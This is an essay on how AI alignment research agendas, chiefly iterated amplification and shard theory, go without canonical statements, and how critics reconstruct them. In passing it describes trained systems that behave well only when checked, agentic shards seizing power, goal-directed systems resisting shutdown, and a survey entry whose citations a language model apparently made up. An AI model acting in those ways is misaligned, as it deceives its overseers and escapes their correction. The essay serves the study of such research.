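# Missing canonical statements of AI alignment agendas and reliance on what proponents know

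## What is an alignment agenda, and what would a canonical statement of one contain?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and a system can score well in training and still have learned something its developers did not want. Checking for this gets harder as systems become better than people at the task. Much of the debate is about systems more capable than today's, and experiments cannot yet settle it, so researchers rely on written argument more than those in most technical fields do.

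An alignment agenda is a programme of research on making AI systems do what people intend, with a view of the problem, a method, and a reason to expect the method to help. For example, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is a plan to build a strong AI by repeatedly combining copies of a weaker, trusted one and training a successor on the result. John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda builds on the hypothesis that many different minds learn similar high-level concepts. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory explains an agent's values as many context-dependent influences formed by reinforcement. An agenda's proponents are the people who work on it and defend it, and its originator is the proponent who first proposed it.

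An agenda can be loosely defined. Arb Research, a research firm, publishes an annual survey of the field, and in the *Methodology* of its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* for 2025 it sorts the work into about 70 agendas. What unites the work in an agenda may be a shared method, a shared aim or, in Arb's phrase, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Arb considers Anthropic's work on circuits, which tries to take apart the computations inside a neural network, very coherent. By contrast, it describes iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of a model's outputs by the teams that finish its training, as leaderless, and estimates that more than 500 people work on it full time. Nobody is in a position to say what such an agenda claims, so a written statement of it could hardly be canonical.

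### The parts of an agenda

To judge an agenda, a reader needs to know the problem it addresses, its assumptions, its method, its claims, why success would help, and how far it has progressed. Arb's entry on *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) is a short example. The problem is that people will have to oversee systems more capable than they are, and the method is to let weaker models supervise stronger ones. The entry also gives a theory of change, the field's term for why success would help. Researchers look for techniques that supervise a stronger model better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They watch whether those techniques fail as capabilities rise, then keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak oversight and measuring where it breaks. For progress, Arb lists papers and estimates that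 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on the agenda.

Assumptions and claims are harder to identify. An assumption is something an agenda's proponents take for granted, while a claim is something they say they have shown or expect to show. In the weak-to-strong case, one claim would be that some form of weak supervision beats RLHF on stronger models. The plan also depends on the assumption that techniques fail gradually enough for someone watching to notice in time. Refuting the claim would show that a technique does not work, but undermining the assumption would count against the whole plan, however good its techniques are.

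Arb did write out the many assumptions behind iterative alignment. They include that alignment is easier than the capabilities that matter, that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practiced it, and that models end up understanding the world through roughly human concepts. This is a reconstruction, meaning an account of an agenda that an outsider has pieced together from its sources. The engineers who do the work may hold only some of these assumptions.

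Agendas differ even in which problem they address. Arb's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to a list of difficulties that the researcher known as davidad drew up in 2023. It counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and only six that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. Arb labels the list "noncanonical", since it reflects one view of the field. A critic who does not know which problem an agenda addresses can easily fault it for failing to solve a different one.

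### Four properties of a canonical statement

A canonical statement is a document that proponents accept as the account of what their agenda now claims. It has four properties:

- acceptance: the proponents agree that it represents them, whoever wrote it;
- coverage: it sets out the main claims, with the assumptions they need, and not just one result;
- a date: it shows when the proponents held these views;
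- replacement: it says which earlier statements, or which parts of them, no longer stand.

An invented agenda, "ladder training", illustrates how each property helps a critic. In ladder training, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. A critic objects that errors accumulate. If each check has an independent 1% chance of passing a flawed model, the chance that at least one of fifty checks does so is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395).

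Suppose the critic learned about the ladder from a student's summary that the proponents never accepted. They can reply that the objection concerns the student's idea and not theirs. If the originator wrote the source but left out the re-testing of every tenth model from scratch, which was mentioned only in a talk, the critic's arithmetic applies to a ladder that nobody means to build. If the critic has two full but undated accounts by the originator, one with the re-tests and one without, either could be the current plan. Even if the accounts are dated, with the re-tests in the 2024 account and missing from the 2026 one, the proponents may have dropped the re-tests or may think them too obvious to repeat. Unless the later document explains the omission, the critic has to guess.

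Proponents of an agenda can accept a statement of it that someone else wrote, but someone has to ask them whether they do. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replaced the label "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment", following the rule of thumb that names should be ones the people covered would endorse. For the 2025 edition, Arb asked 50 researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew. Even so, people whose work was covered in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* commented under it that their entry linked to three outputs under titles that did not exist and listed a critique that did not exist at all. They suspected that a language model had made these up.

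One member's account of a group's agenda may not commit the other members. In late 2025, Arb recorded OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and added that Boaz Barak, a researcher there, offers personal views.

The current version of an agenda is what its proponents hold at a given date, whether or not they have written it down. A written statement can be months behind the current version even when it is dated and says which agenda it replaces. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, had aimed for a full understanding of their mechanisms and now concentrates more on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A year earlier Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind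 was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. Both documents are dated, name the agenda they leave behind, and place the change "over the past year". In each case, a critic working from the team's older papers could have been arguing for part of that year against a position the team was already giving up.

### Why a claim may be out of a critic's reach

Some claims are written down publicly but scattered, perhaps in a comment under one post and a footnote to another, and finding them takes time. Arb gathered more than 3,000 links for its 2025 edition and kept about 800, and still spent only about two hours on each entry.

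Other claims are known but unpublished. Proponents have already put them into words in a private draft, an internal memo or a conversation, and could readily release them. Arb mostly leaves out "underground gdoc samizdat", its term for the Google documents that researchers circulate among themselves, and concedes that its picture is off by "some additional unknown factor" because it uses only public information.

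A claim may also rely on tacit knowledge, meaning things proponents know but have not written down, or cannot easily write down. An agenda can lack a statement for any of these reasons even when its proponents hold precise views and would gladly explain them. This differs from deliberate vagueness, in which an author chooses loose wording to protect a position from criticism.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay on later work in this tradition, points out that the slogan could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at any one time, or that they can never tell some of it.

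The sociologist Harry Collins at first put both possibilities into one definition. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. Collins later separated the two. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that some knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to hear. He calls this relational tacit knowledge and thinks that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.

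Other knowledge is hard to tell. It may be a bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, or a judgement that people acquire by belonging to a community, like a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. Collins doubts that anyone will put the communal kind into words by small steps from what is now understood. (Secrets count as tacit on this scheme. A critic of an agenda has reason to class them with unpublished claims instead, because whoever keeps the secret can usually state it.)

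Much of what puzzles outsiders about alignment agendas is probably easy to explain. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* describes being confused at first by posts that relied on unstated background about a research agenda. Conversations cleared up much of this confusion, especially during Refine, an incubator for alignment researchers. A researcher's sense of which simplified version of a problem is worth studying, however, might be hard to explain.

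Collins observes that knowledge nobody has yet bothered to spell out "looks and feels just like" the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge, because in every case a learner needs contact with someone who has it. So when proponents reply that a critic has missed something they never wrote down, the critic cannot tell whether learning it would take an hour's conversation or a year of working together. The unspoken thing may also not be knowledge at all. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues against Collins that the more one stresses that something is tacit, the less clear it becomes that anybody knows anything. A mistake that proponents had never put into words would be just as hard for the critic to find.

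### Where alignment work appears

In April 2026 the team behind the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, concluded that no existing outlet for alignment research had a strong claim to be the canonical destination. The team had considered traditional journals, machine-learning conferences, workshops, preprints, reports from research organisations and online forums.

The forums matter most for agendas. LessWrong is a public site where people post essays and argue about them in the comments. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. It officially opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

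Papers usually go to arXiv, an open repository that doesn't require peer review. Companies also run research blogs, where some of what they post is openly provisional. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a result in *Circuits Updates* under a notice that readers should treat such items like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and that Anthropic's team will probably never write a paper about some of them. Researchers also give talks, for instance at the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), and share drafts, which outsiders see only if somebody sends them the link.

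A journal article stays fixed after publication. The Alignment Journal promises a permanent version of record, and authors who submit an expanded version of an earlier paper must explain to the editors what differs. If an article is wrong, the journal can attach a correction or retraction. Journals don't flag an article merely because its author has changed their mind, but critics at least get a stable text, and often an account of how the next one differs. arXiv provides part of this by numbering the versions of a paper and keeping the old ones.

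A forum has no editor who asks how a new post affects the previous one. An author who changes their mind can edit the old post, but then the wording that critics quoted is no longer there. Arb openly edits its survey this way, inviting readers to report errors in the comments so that it can correct them. The author can instead write a new post, but readers will still reach the old one through links and searches. Sometimes the author mentions the change in a reply halfway down a comment thread. Adding a one-line notice to the top of the old post would take a minute, but the author has to remember the post, decide how much of it still stands, and do the same for every other post that made the same claim.

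*The Alignment Journal*, which opened to submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), may not fill the gap. Its editors decline without review "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". That rule could well exclude a document that gathered an agenda's assumptions in one place and listed the claims its proponents had abandoned, because such a document need not contain any new results.

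## What happens when an agenda is explained over many years in many places?

Paul Christiano explained iterated amplification on a blog, in a curated sequence of forum posts, in interviews and in comments on other people's summaries. Readers who studied these sources closely still misunderstood important parts of the scheme.

### How iterated amplification works

The scheme starts with a weak AI that people can trust. In Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), developers train this system to take actions that a person would approve of on seeing them, and to answer questions about why it took them. They also limit it, for example by restricting how long it can reflect on a question, so that an overseer can recognise anything dangerous it does. They then repeat two steps:

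1. Amplification: many copies of the trusted system work together, or one copy works for much longer. The copies split a hard task into easier ones and combine the results. The team is more capable than a single copy, but slow and expensive to run.
2. Distillation: developers train a new system to do quickly what the team does slowly. It learns partly by imitating the team and partly from rewards that the team helps to set. Testers also look for situations that would tempt it to misbehave.

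Copies of the new system then make up the next team.

Chi Nguyen, who later wrote a long summary of the agenda, expressed the arithmetic in symbols. Amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation loses d, so the successor has ability X + a − d. If X is 10, a is 5 and d is 2, the successor has ability 13. It is stronger than the system it replaces but weaker than the team that trains it, which has ability 15, so the team should be able to check its work.

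The argument for safety is inductive. In the preface to his sequence (2018), Christiano wrote that he hoped a team of the smartest agents so far could, at every point in training, oversee the training of a slightly smarter, aligned successor. The chain starts from an aligned human, so if every step preserves alignment, every system in the chain is aligned, however capable it becomes. After a failed step, the overseers of all later systems should not be trusted.

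Amplification can fail even when each copy means well. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't understand the purpose of that subgoal, pursues it by counting every view three times.

Copies can also make mistakes. Suppose each one answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is right about 90% of the time, and a vote among eleven about 99%. But copies of the same system may well make the same mistakes, and then voting helps much less. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for combining unreliable answers into a reliable one. He also wanted to reduce the range of inputs that could make a whole team behave unpredictably, such as a strangely compelling argument, and he called this "security amplification".

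In distillation, the new system may lose details of what the team cared about, or learn to behave well only when the team is checking. The team therefore audits it at random and penalises it heavily if its reasons for an action look subversive. Christiano wants each step to preserve corrigibility as well as good intentions. Zhu explains corrigibility as extreme caution about whether one is really helping, so that a system in doubt asks its overseer. But Zhu called it an open question how to make aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour.

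### A blog, a summary and an FAQ

Christiano worked the idea out in blog posts, many of which dealt with one part of it. An earlier formulation went by the name ALBA. People later called the agenda iterated amplification, iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. *Iterated amplification*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, lists at least twenty terms that Christiano often used, among them "informed oversight", "act-based agent" and "HCH". (HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an idealised, endlessly branching team of people who pass parts of a problem to one another.)

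Christiano's confidence was changing in these years. In a later account that he called slightly simplified, he said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification could plausibly work without too many big changes. The best-known attempts to explain the agenda to outsiders came after that.

Ajeya Cotra's summary was on Christiano's blog by early March 2018, and Zhu recommended it as the introduction to read. It appeared again in November in Christiano's sequence. So Cotra wrote the usual introduction to Christiano's agenda, although he published it himself.

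That same March, Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of the approach. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page lists several posts from that spring trying to clarify the agenda, including *My confusions with Paul's Agenda* by the user Vaniver. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk and a critic of the scheme, complained of "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind.

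Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July 2018. Zhu had been very confused about the agenda, had talked to others with similar confusions, and had checked points with Christiano many times. Earlier drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. Christiano had no major disagreement with the final text and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. Zhu reported this in a note near the top, apparently after Yudkowsky commented that he didn't want to put much effort into arguing with the FAQ until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it.

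The FAQ is an endorsed summary, meaning a reconstruction that a proponent has confirmed is fair. One reader reported that the FAQ let them understand the agenda as a whole for the first time, rather than in pieces, and they later went to work on the agenda.

The endorsement leaves some things unclear. Zhu described the text as "my own views of Paul's views" and added arguments to it. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible system will want to become more corrigible. Zhu supported this by comparing such a system to "epistemically corrigible humans", people who know that they reason badly and keep trying to improve. The comparison seems to be Zhu's own, so refuting it would not necessarily refute Christiano's reasons. Zhu also did not list the errors in the earlier drafts, so anyone who had learned the agenda from a draft could not tell which beliefs to drop.

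Zhu corrected a misreading that was common at the time, that the scheme is only repeated imitation. On this reading, developers run an aligned assistant for a long time, train a successor to imitate the result, then repeat the process with the successor. The natural objection is that each imitation loses a few subtle details, so little of the original alignment may remain after 100 rounds. Zhu accepted this objection but answered in the FAQ that imitation mainly gets the new system started. Most of the assurance of alignment should come from rewarding the system on a wide range of tasks and questioning it about its reasoning.

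This reply leaves a different worry, because the scheme now depends on whether the team can get honest, comprehensible explanations from the new system. Zhu conceded that nothing guarantees the explanations will be honest. He called making them comprehensible a major open problem and noted that Christiano was then working on it more than on any other. A critic who relied on the imitation reading would have focused on a less important part of the scheme and missed the part Christiano found hardest.

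That reading also had some basis. Evan Hubinger's May 2020 comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI included two versions of amplification that relied on imitation. But he paired each with a separate safeguard, either oversight during training or a search for inputs that would make the system misbehave.

### The sequence

From November 2018 to February 2019, Christiano published a curated sequence of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It has five parts: the problem, the intuitions behind the scheme, the scheme, its open problems, and possible approaches to some of them. He thought the intuitions, though much less formal, might matter more than the scheme. In the preface he described the agenda as preliminary and "best understood as a research program rather than a worked out solution".

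The closest thing the agenda ever had to a canonical statement was a set of texts that its originator chose and ordered himself. The texts covered the problem, the method and the gaps.

The dates on the posts are misleading, however. In July 2018 Zhu had already referred readers to at least nine of these texts by title, including *Corrigibility* and *Capability amplification*. LessWrong dates those nine texts between 22 November 2018 and 6 February 2019, which must be when they were reposted there, not when Christiano wrote them. A reader who chose the post with the latest date to find his latest view could end up with an older text.

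It was also hard to tell which posts belonged to the sequence. One reader noticed that *Security amplification* and *Meta-execution* were missing from its overview, even though notices under neighbouring posts had announced them as the next instalments. By 2025, LessWrong's page on the topic listed 62 posts, 17 of them by Christiano alone, but none of the four in which the sequence sets out the problem.

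Another reader, who had read much of the sequence twice, could not see how its opening post connected to the rest. That post is about how to use an AI that already has human-level abilities, while most of the sequence is about training one from scratch. Someone replied that people had long been confused about the motivation for Christiano's research, but that many more now understood it at a basic level than three years earlier. They credited the sequence, Zhu's FAQ, and later writing by Hubinger and others. Some of the vocabulary that made the motivation seem obvious to the second reader had not existed when the sequence came out.

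Meanwhile, Christiano and Amodei presented the method on OpenAI's blog alongside related ideas and said they had explored all of them only in a preliminary way. A bibliography on the EA Forum includes a long interview from October 2018 and two pages that only list Christiano's discussions, one for those with Yudkowsky and one for those with the researcher Wei Dai.

Christiano himself did not always remember exactly what he had said. In August 2019 an interviewer for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* suggested that the October interview had probably covered much of his reasoning. He agreed, and said he did not remember exactly what was in it, "but it was a lot of words". He was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. On the wider question of what evidence would change his mind about AI risk, he said that his views were "shifting all over the place", and that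 they varied from day to day more because he was inconsistent than because he had really changed his mind. Critics should be careful about relying heavily on any single remark of his from this period.

### A summary that was a year old when it appeared

Nguyen wrote the summary in about four weeks in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nguyen started with no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety, and chose to be "wrong rather than vague" so that others could see where the account was mistaken. Nguyen meant to restructure and correct the text but did not get to it for a year, and published it as it was on 15 August 2020. It covers nothing released after September 2019.

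Christiano reviewed part of the summary, and Nguyen inserted his comments word for word next to the passages they corrected. Nguyen stated that this did not mean Christiano endorsed any of it. Nguyen later warned in a comment that Christiano had read only the first third or half, then noticed that the post did not make this clear. One posted copy of the summary now states this limit and warns readers about the second half in particular. Another copy still says only that Christiano reviewed "part" of it, so its readers cannot tell which of the uncorrected passages he read.

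Christiano corrected the claim, among others, that iterated amplification tries to make a safe version of self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. He replied that it had no particular connection with self-play. He wanted safe systems that could compete with everything reinforcement learning produces, and with deep learning more broadly, and he thought imitation could plausibly turn out to be the method that mattered.

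If the agenda were a safe form of self-play, a critic could fairly object that it would not help with most AI systems, which learn in other ways. That objection does not apply to what Christiano had in mind. A harder objection is that his scheme has to keep up with whatever training method works best, including methods nobody has invented yet.

The imitation and self-play readings probably both owe something to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It improved by searching ahead from its current estimates of good moves (amplification) and then training those estimates on what the search found (distillation). Christiano wrote a post about the parallel, and Nguyen used the program to introduce the idea. But AlphaGo Zero has a clear score to maximise and nobody has to question it about its motives, so someone who learns the scheme from this example can easily leave out the safeguards. It also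 learned by playing itself, though Christiano pointed out in his comments that the early examples merely happened to be board games, and that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, seemed to use the same approach on single-player games.

Christiano also corrected Nguyen's account of the scheme's aim and pace. Nguyen had written that it should prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano narrowed this to intentional catastrophic actions. Nguyen had said the repetitions could take anything from seconds to millennia, but Christiano expected them to run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long. In another comment, he disowned a claim about corrigibility that he thought he might once have made.

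Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, found the visible corrections more useful than a clean text because they showed what people were likely to misunderstand. But the corrections could not bring the summary up to date. When a reader asked which papers or posts represented Christiano's current views on corrigibility, Nguyen had no good answer and doubted having had one even a year earlier. Nguyen shared a few old links without vouching for them.

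Christiano did not correct every misreading. On *Stupid questions*, another page on Rice's wiki, a reader wondered why developers could not stop after the first round and use the human-level AI they had. The reader eventually worked out alone that the first round produces an AI below human level, and that "the writeup itself was confusing". In August 2021 another forum user argued that iterated amplification was no more powerful than plain imitation. The post drew no comments, and its author later wondered whether the argument was wrong or just already familiar.

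### Is the agenda still current?

Some time after March 2021, a newcomer found the sequence through a beginners' FAQ on how to get started in alignment research. The newcomer enjoyed the first few posts, then noticed that many of them dated from 2018. A March 2021 article by Christiano gave the impression that he had found problems with the scheme and moved on to something called imitative generalization. So the newcomer asked, in a comment under the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

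Christiano's reply contains more about the state of the agenda than the sequence does. He still considered iterated amplification a plausible way to train systems with superhuman abilities, but nobody had fully worked it out, and every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way. He now thought there were limits on how capable the resulting systems could be. Overseers who can only break questions into parts may be unable to access some of what a model has learned. The tree of sub-questions also can't grow indefinitely, and the models' capability seemed to limit its size. He had discussed some of these problems before 2018, but it was unclear then whether they would force a fundamental change or only minor adjustments.

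Those problems had led to imitative generalization. Roughly, a machine searches for a human-readable description of what some data show, and people use it to judge new cases. Christiano regarded this as continuous with iterated amplification, with very similar assumptions and basically the same limit. It did not handle every case either, and he and his colleagues were now concentrating on the hardest cases for such methods and planned to write about that soon.

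Christiano also rejected the newcomer's word "paradigm" and preferred to call both methods "training strategies". His way of working had stayed the same. He proposed a strategy that seemed able to avert catastrophe in every case identified so far, then looked for a new case in which it would fail. He contrasted this with recursive reward modelling, in which weaker systems together judge a stronger one's actions partly by how they turn out. That approach clearly breaks down in some possible situations, though perhaps only long after AI has changed the world. In his own research, Christiano was not comfortable relying on the breakdown coming that late, but he called this a methodological choice that most people did not share.

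On this account, iterated amplification was still a method that somebody might use, but it was no longer Christiano's main focus. Outsiders had taken the name to mean his whole agenda, while he now described it as one attempt within a longer search. A critic who showed that the 2018 scheme failed in some possible case would have been helping with his research as much as refuting it.

Another commenter called the newcomer's question "a very good point" and recalled that Christiano was working on new posts summarising his more recent approach. The commenter did not know when the posts would be ready but offered to ask him how best to update the sequence.

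In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. By August 2022 Evan Murphy had posted *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*. (Debate is a related method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.) So a reader who followed the field learned of a counterexample to IDA from a report on a different problem.

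After that, the idea appeared mostly as part of other people's work. LessWrong lists a 2023 introduction to supervising capable systems by splitting up tasks, and a January 2025 proposal to use the same kind of repetition to make models interpretable. In a discussion of when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI agents, one participant used a version of iterated amplification to illustrate how safety might be preserved through several handovers, but conceded that this version was probably far from the best.

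The sequence itself changed little. In July 2025 it was still the only one on Christiano's LessWrong profile. In September 2026 its main page still described iterated amplification as "one current approach to alignment", and a second page for the same posts still listed the sequence as "upcoming".

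## How do critics reconstruct an agenda that nobody has set out in full?

Like iterated amplification, shard theory had a curated sequence of posts, but each post argued for part of the theory and none listed all its claims. Two outsiders, Lawrence Chan and Leon Lang, each wrote such a list in the winter of 2022–23.

### The baby and the juice

Turner and Pope explain shards with a baby who drinks juice. The taste of sugar sets off a reward circuit that the baby was born with, and the reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it. At first this produces a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of the baby. Later the baby learns to keep track of a room, including juice that is out of sight. One day it happens to turn round, sees the juice behind it, and the reflex takes over. The reward now also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind the baby. After many such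 episodes the baby has a juice shard, which is a set of habits that lead towards juice, each active only in suitable situations.

The baby also acquires other shards, such as ones for playing with toys or getting adults' attention. If it kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back, it would get neither, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course. Turner and Pope describe the shards as "bidding" for plans. The juice shard influences the planner in ways that have led to plans with juice in them before.

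The baby ends up wanting juice, not the reward signal itself. If AI systems learn in a similar way, a system trained on rewards will not necessarily seek reward. It will have a mixture of values that depends on what it was doing when the rewards came. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without looking like one. He hopes developers who understand the process can choose training that produces the values they want, and he has sketched a training plan for an AI that reliably cares about diamonds.

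### What a critic had to read in 2022

*Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), began in July. The sixth post explains the theory itself in more than 7,000 words. The earlier posts argue, among other things, that the genome cannot encode human values directly and that evolution is a bad analogy for training an AI. In December Turner added an essay against dividing alignment into an "outer" problem of choosing the right objective and an "inner" problem of getting a system to pursue it. A topic page, also called *Shard Theory*, lists posts on the agenda and gives its reading time as 47 minutes.

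A critic also had to follow the arguments about these posts. Nate Soares had published four objections to the diamond plan. Thomas Kwa had described how an alignment plan based on shards might fail and defined many of the theory's key terms. Other explanations were given in conversation. Team Shard, the loose group around the theory, was formally part of a mentoring programme called SERI MATS, but its members talked with alignment researchers all over Berkeley.

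David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), came out of the same programme, with feedback from Pope and Turner. A commenter who liked it still worried that it went too fast for new readers, and called part of it "shard theory 201" rather than 101. Chan, by contrast, found the existing introductions long-winded and aimed at beginners. Machine-learning researchers who wanted to argue with the theory needed a short list of claims in terms they already used.

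One of them, beren (2022), tried to translate the theory into those terms. beren tried to explain why behaviour should split into separate shards and what it would mean for shards in a neural network to compete or form coalitions, and began the answer with "My best guess here".

### Chan's nine theses

Chan published *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* in December 2022. He worked from the posts and from several conversations with Turner, and Charles Foster, one of the sequence's authors, commented on the write-up. In slightly simplified form, the theses are:

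1. Agents are well described as made of shards, which influence decisions in particular contexts.
2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, not about sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent ends up pursuing.
5. "Agentic" shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will seize power.
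6. An agent's values depend heavily on the course of its training and relatively little on its architecture.
7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.
8. "Goal misgeneralization", in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, is not a problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how people form values.

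Chan explains what is new in each thesis and keeps most of his own opinions for a later part of the post, so a proponent can accept his description and still reject his criticism. For example, many researchers already agreed that a trained system might not pursue its reward. Chan identifies a stronger claim in thesis 4, that the mismatch is usually so large that it is a mistake to think of the agent as maximising reward at all. He then objects that as systems train on more varied tasks, fewer accidental substitutes for reward will match it on all of them, so training should favour systems that pursue reward directly.

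A defender of the theory disputed this in the comments and eventually estimated a 2–5% chance that agents will decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they will care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Someone who had read only thesis 4 could easily have expected the second number to be much lower.

For thesis 5, Chan describes how one shard might displace another. A "be healthy" shard steers someone away from the sweet shop, so the sweets shard never becomes active and reinforcement never strengthens it. In his toy version, the agent follows each shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of that shard's score. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 3, the sweets shard's share falls to about 5% (1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047), even though its own score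 hasn't changed.

Chan also had some evidence against thesis 7. Small networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic do it by combining waves of a few frequencies. He compared four networks trained with the same data and settings but different random starting points. Three used four main frequencies and the other used three, and the frequencies differed between networks. He took this as a sign that controlling the outcome of training would be hard in practice. Learning arithmetic is very different from learning values, but the thesis is definite enough for experiments to count for or against it.

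Chan dated the theses to December 2022 and expected the proponents to revise many of them. He warned that, as an outsider, he was "probably misrepresenting Team Shard's beliefs in a few places", and he asked readers not to blame the team for justifications he had left out. His list has wide coverage, but he did not present it as one that the proponents had accepted.

Chan also acknowledged that he could not find a precise definition of a shard, a procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent, or specific claims about the form of the bids, the weight of each shard, or how the planner combines the bids. Shard theorists also disagreed about whether the inborn reward circuitry can depend on what the agent has learned about the world, so he put a question mark at that point in his diagram. Without these notes, a critic might spend days looking for a definition that did not exist.

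Turner acknowledged part of this gap. When a reader complained that his account began with simple reflexes and ended with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but left out what happens in between, he agreed that there was "a substantial gap". He also mentioned "some more models beyond what I've shared publicly" and said he was writing pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the missing part he had already worked out.

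### Lang's ten claims

Lang published *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* on 13 January 2023. He had deliberately not read Chan's post, so that his own account would be more independent. He thought it was confused to ask whether one agrees with shard theory, and preferred to treat it as "a bag of related claims" that people should judge separately. He set out ten main claims, six of which do not need the concept of a shard. He agreed with two, tentatively agreed with two more, and took no side on the rest.

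The two lists divide the theory differently, so matching them takes some judgement.

| Claim | Chan | Lang |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement forms shards, which influence decisions in particular contexts | Thesis 1 | Yes |
| Shards use a model of the world and bid for plans | Theses 2 and 3 | Yes, with more detail on bids |
| Trained agents do not pursue reward by default | Thesis 4 | Yes |
| Dividing alignment into inner and outer problems is misleading | Under thesis 8 | Yes, but not that misgeneralization is no problem |
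| People form their values by learning during their lives | Under thesis 9 | Yes |
| Agentic shards seize power | Thesis 5 | No |
| Values depend on the course of training more than on architecture | Thesis 6 | Not as a separate claim |
| Developers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule | Thesis 7 | Not as a separate claim |
| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values | In passing | Yes |
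| Training creates "actors", which follow learned drives, not "graders", which look for whatever scores best on an internal evaluation | No | Yes |
| Advanced AI might not reason in a simple way from consequences | No | Yes |
| Shards may eventually reflect and agree on a single utility function | No | Yes |

When Lang finally read Chan's post, he recommended it even to people who had read his own. He listed what his own post lacked or stressed less, including the planner, the comparison with other models of agents, how values depend on the course of training, and how agentic shards deprive other shards of reinforcement. He did not list what Chan had missed.

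Lang and Chan also differed about how shards bid for actions. Lang had written that shards add up their scores for each possible action in a network's last layer, and that the totals determine how likely the agent is to take each one. Chan had reported that the theory made no specific claims about this, a version Lang called "a bit more conservative" than his own speculations. For details of the addition, Lang had referred readers to an outsider's guess at a machine-learning interpretation of the theory, apparently beren's.

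Chan and Lang also describe late training differently. In Chan's account, agentic shards take control. In Lang's, drawn from Turner's diamond plan, the shards come to understand one another and agree to divide the future according to each one's chances of winning a fight. Both accounts could be true if a few agentic shards took over and then bargained among themselves. Neither list makes clear whether Turner and Pope expected this.

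Lang was unsure of some of his claims from the start. Turner had told him that the exact claim about reasoning from consequences was not yet public, so Lang wrote a version he called "very vague". He admitted in a footnote that he could have asked Turner or Pope what they thought, but he was impatient to finish the article. Readers corrected what he said about graders. One pointed out that some training methods do build a grader, and that programs like AlphaZero use one to plan their moves. The reader thought the claim should be about systems that think mainly about the grader itself. Another pointed to a clarification Turner had made elsewhere, and Lang conceded that he had misunderstood Turner's claim.

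### What agreement between reconstructions can show

If two people read the same scattered posts and independently find the same claim in them, the posts probably express it clearly enough to argue about. By this test, much of shard theory was fairly definite by the end of 2022. Critics could object to its claim that trained agents do not pursue reward by default, and proponents were unlikely to reply that nobody had ever claimed this.

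Chan had talked with Turner, and Turner had commented on an early version of Lang's article, so the two authors may have agreed on some points because Turner had explained those points to both in the same way. Their agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had worked only from the posts.

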